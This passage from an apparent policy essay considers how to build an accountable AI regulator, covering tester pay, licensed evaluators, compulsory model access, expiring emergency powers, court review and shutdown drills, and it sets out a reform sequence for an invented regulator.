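Special pay is probably the quickest way to recruit testers. Several American banking regulators have set their own pay scales since 1989, and an AI regulator could do the same. It would still lose some recruits to developers, as Brussels does, and people hired from developers may hope to go back. A rule against returning to a developer within a year or two would reduce the risk of capture but make the job less attractive.

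Public computing power would let a regulator test a model without its developer watching. California's frontier act of 2025 provides for a consortium to plan a public cluster called CalCompute. The cluster would be of limited use for such tests unless the regulator also had the model's weights, and university researchers will want to use it too. Renting computing power is more flexible, but several of the largest cloud companies also develop frontier models.

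California has gone further than most governments in licensing outside evaluators. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Governor Newsom notes that he had just signed a framework for certifying independent organisations that review AI models for safety. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. The approach draws heavily on the ideas of the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who advised on California's November proposals. She proposes that the public decide how much risk to accept, and that private bodies under public supervision compete to work out how to meet that standard.

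Competition between evaluators should help the tests keep up with the technology. But if developers choose and pay their evaluators, the evaluators may compete to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. A regulator can prevent this by assigning the evaluators itself and repeating a sample of their tests, so it needs good testers of its own even if it licenses outside evaluators.

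Compulsory access would stop developers from deciding which models anyone tests. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes introducing it gradually. Developers would first notify the government of large training runs, then submit risk assessments before training, and eventually need permission to release a model. A developer that refused would lose access to advanced chips. A large company would find that harder to absorb than a fine, which the AI Now Institute says can become little more than a "budget line". In the United States, though, the power to cut off chips would probably belong to the Commerce Department, and courts rarely review its decisions on chips. Handing over model weights would also create another place they could be stolen from.

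### Ways to add checks

An expiry date works only if legislators don't renew the power out of habit. An office that is due to expire can't offer anyone a career, so it is better to let the emergency power lapse and keep the staff. California's 2025 act uses a gentler method, requiring the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law every year (Governor of California, 2025). This may keep the law current, but an unneeded power will survive until somebody repeals it. Acemoglu and Robinson's model supports a short first term, because a despotic path gets harder to leave the longer a country stays on it.

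Merits appeals are a strong but slow check. For emergencies, the law could let a regulator act at once but make the order lapse unless a judge confirms it within, say, ten days. The US Supreme Court set a precedent in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, when it held that a censor must go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof. Whether releasing a model counts as speech is still unsettled, but a procedure that met this standard would be legally safer either way. Judges would need technical advisers who work for neither side.

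The FDA has to explain a refusal in detail and in writing. A similar duty for AI regulators would have forced the Commerce Department to state in June what was wrong with Anthropic's models. Some reasons would reveal how to misuse a model, so a regulator might have to delay publishing them. Companies may also report less about incidents if they expect publicity. Bastians and Herbosch note that the AI Act lets European regulators share incident information with American ones. That helps only if companies report incidents, and Bastians and Herbosch cite a June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal as another sign of underreporting.

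A regulator also needs to rehearse using its shutdown power. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* asks whether anyone has ever tested the shutdown procedure. A yearly drill would show the regulator whether its order reaches the right people and whether the developer can obey it.

### A sequence for an invented regulator

Take the invented regulator from the backlog calculation, which has 20 technical staff and must evaluate 30 new frontier models a year. Suppose five of the staff write guidance, and poor access stretches each evaluation from 60 staff-weeks to 90. The regulator completes seven evaluations a year, which gives it a load of 4.3. It publishes nothing, so few people outside know. It could reform in this order:

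| Reform | Check that comes with it | Evaluations it can complete per year | Load | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish figures on staff, evaluations and refusals | Outside audit of the figures | 7 | 4.3 | The regulator starts to count shorter tests as evaluations |
| Right to receive each model ten weeks before release | Fast appeal to a court | 11 | 2.7 | The regulator never enforces the right, or models arrive late |
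| Special pay and 20 more testers | Limits on returning to developers | 26 | 1.2 | Posts stay vacant, or testers leave within a year |
| Licensed outside evaluators | The regulator assigns them and repeats some tests | 40 | 0.75 | Evaluators pass models that fail the repeat tests |
| Power to delay a release for 30 days | A judge must confirm each delay, and the power expires after five years | 40 | 0.75 | Delays fall on the government's critics, or judges approve them without seeing the evidence |

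Publication comes first because it needs little money and shows whether staff or access is the tighter limit. Fixing access comes before hiring, although hiring first would raise output more, to 17 evaluations instead of 11. Developers could undo that gain by refusing to cooperate, and a legislature is more likely to pay for testers who are sure to have something to test. Outside evaluators then cut the regulator's own work to 40 staff-weeks per model, including ten for checking, and the spare capacity can go to repeat tests.

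The power to delay a release comes last because the regulator can't support a delay with good evidence until then. A disaster may upset this order. If an AI system kills people while the regulator is still completing 11 evaluations a year, the legislature is unlikely to wait for the regulator to hire more staff. It could grant the power early, have it expire after six months, and borrow testers from a safety institute in the meantime. If legislators then renew the power without having paid for new staff, the regulator will have more authority but still be unable to judge when to use it.

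Even after the last reform, only the regulator's design supports calling it shackled. No one can be confident in the label until someone has contested a delay and the regulator has obeyed a ruling against it.

### Whether anyone can design a shackled regulator

Acemoglu and Robinson warn in *The Narrow Corridor* that liberty depends on people who are organised and alert enough to defend it, and that nobody can engineer it through a clever system of checks and balances. The sequence above is the kind of system they distrust. A legislature could adopt every item in it, and the regulator might still answer only to the companies, which have the lawyers to use each right of appeal.

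However, the sources Acemoglu and Robinson cite suggest that a regulator's design can make some difference. They cite Elinor Ostrom's finding that groups may need outside help to act together, and that a government can provide it, for example by protecting free speech and setting up courts. They also cite Charles Tilly, who found that British protest in the late 18th and early 19th centuries changed from local quarrels into national movements as the state grew. A regulator that makes visible decisions gives people something to organise around, which a paper regulator does not.

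The law can make organising easier. It could let a patients' group or a trade union challenge the regulator for failing to act, pay for an independent expert when such a case has merit, and require an answer to every serious complaint by a fixed date. But it can't make anyone bring a complaint. The power to delay releases comes up for renewal after five years. If only developers have used the appeals and complaint procedures by then, the public has no working check on the regulator, even if the statute provides for one.
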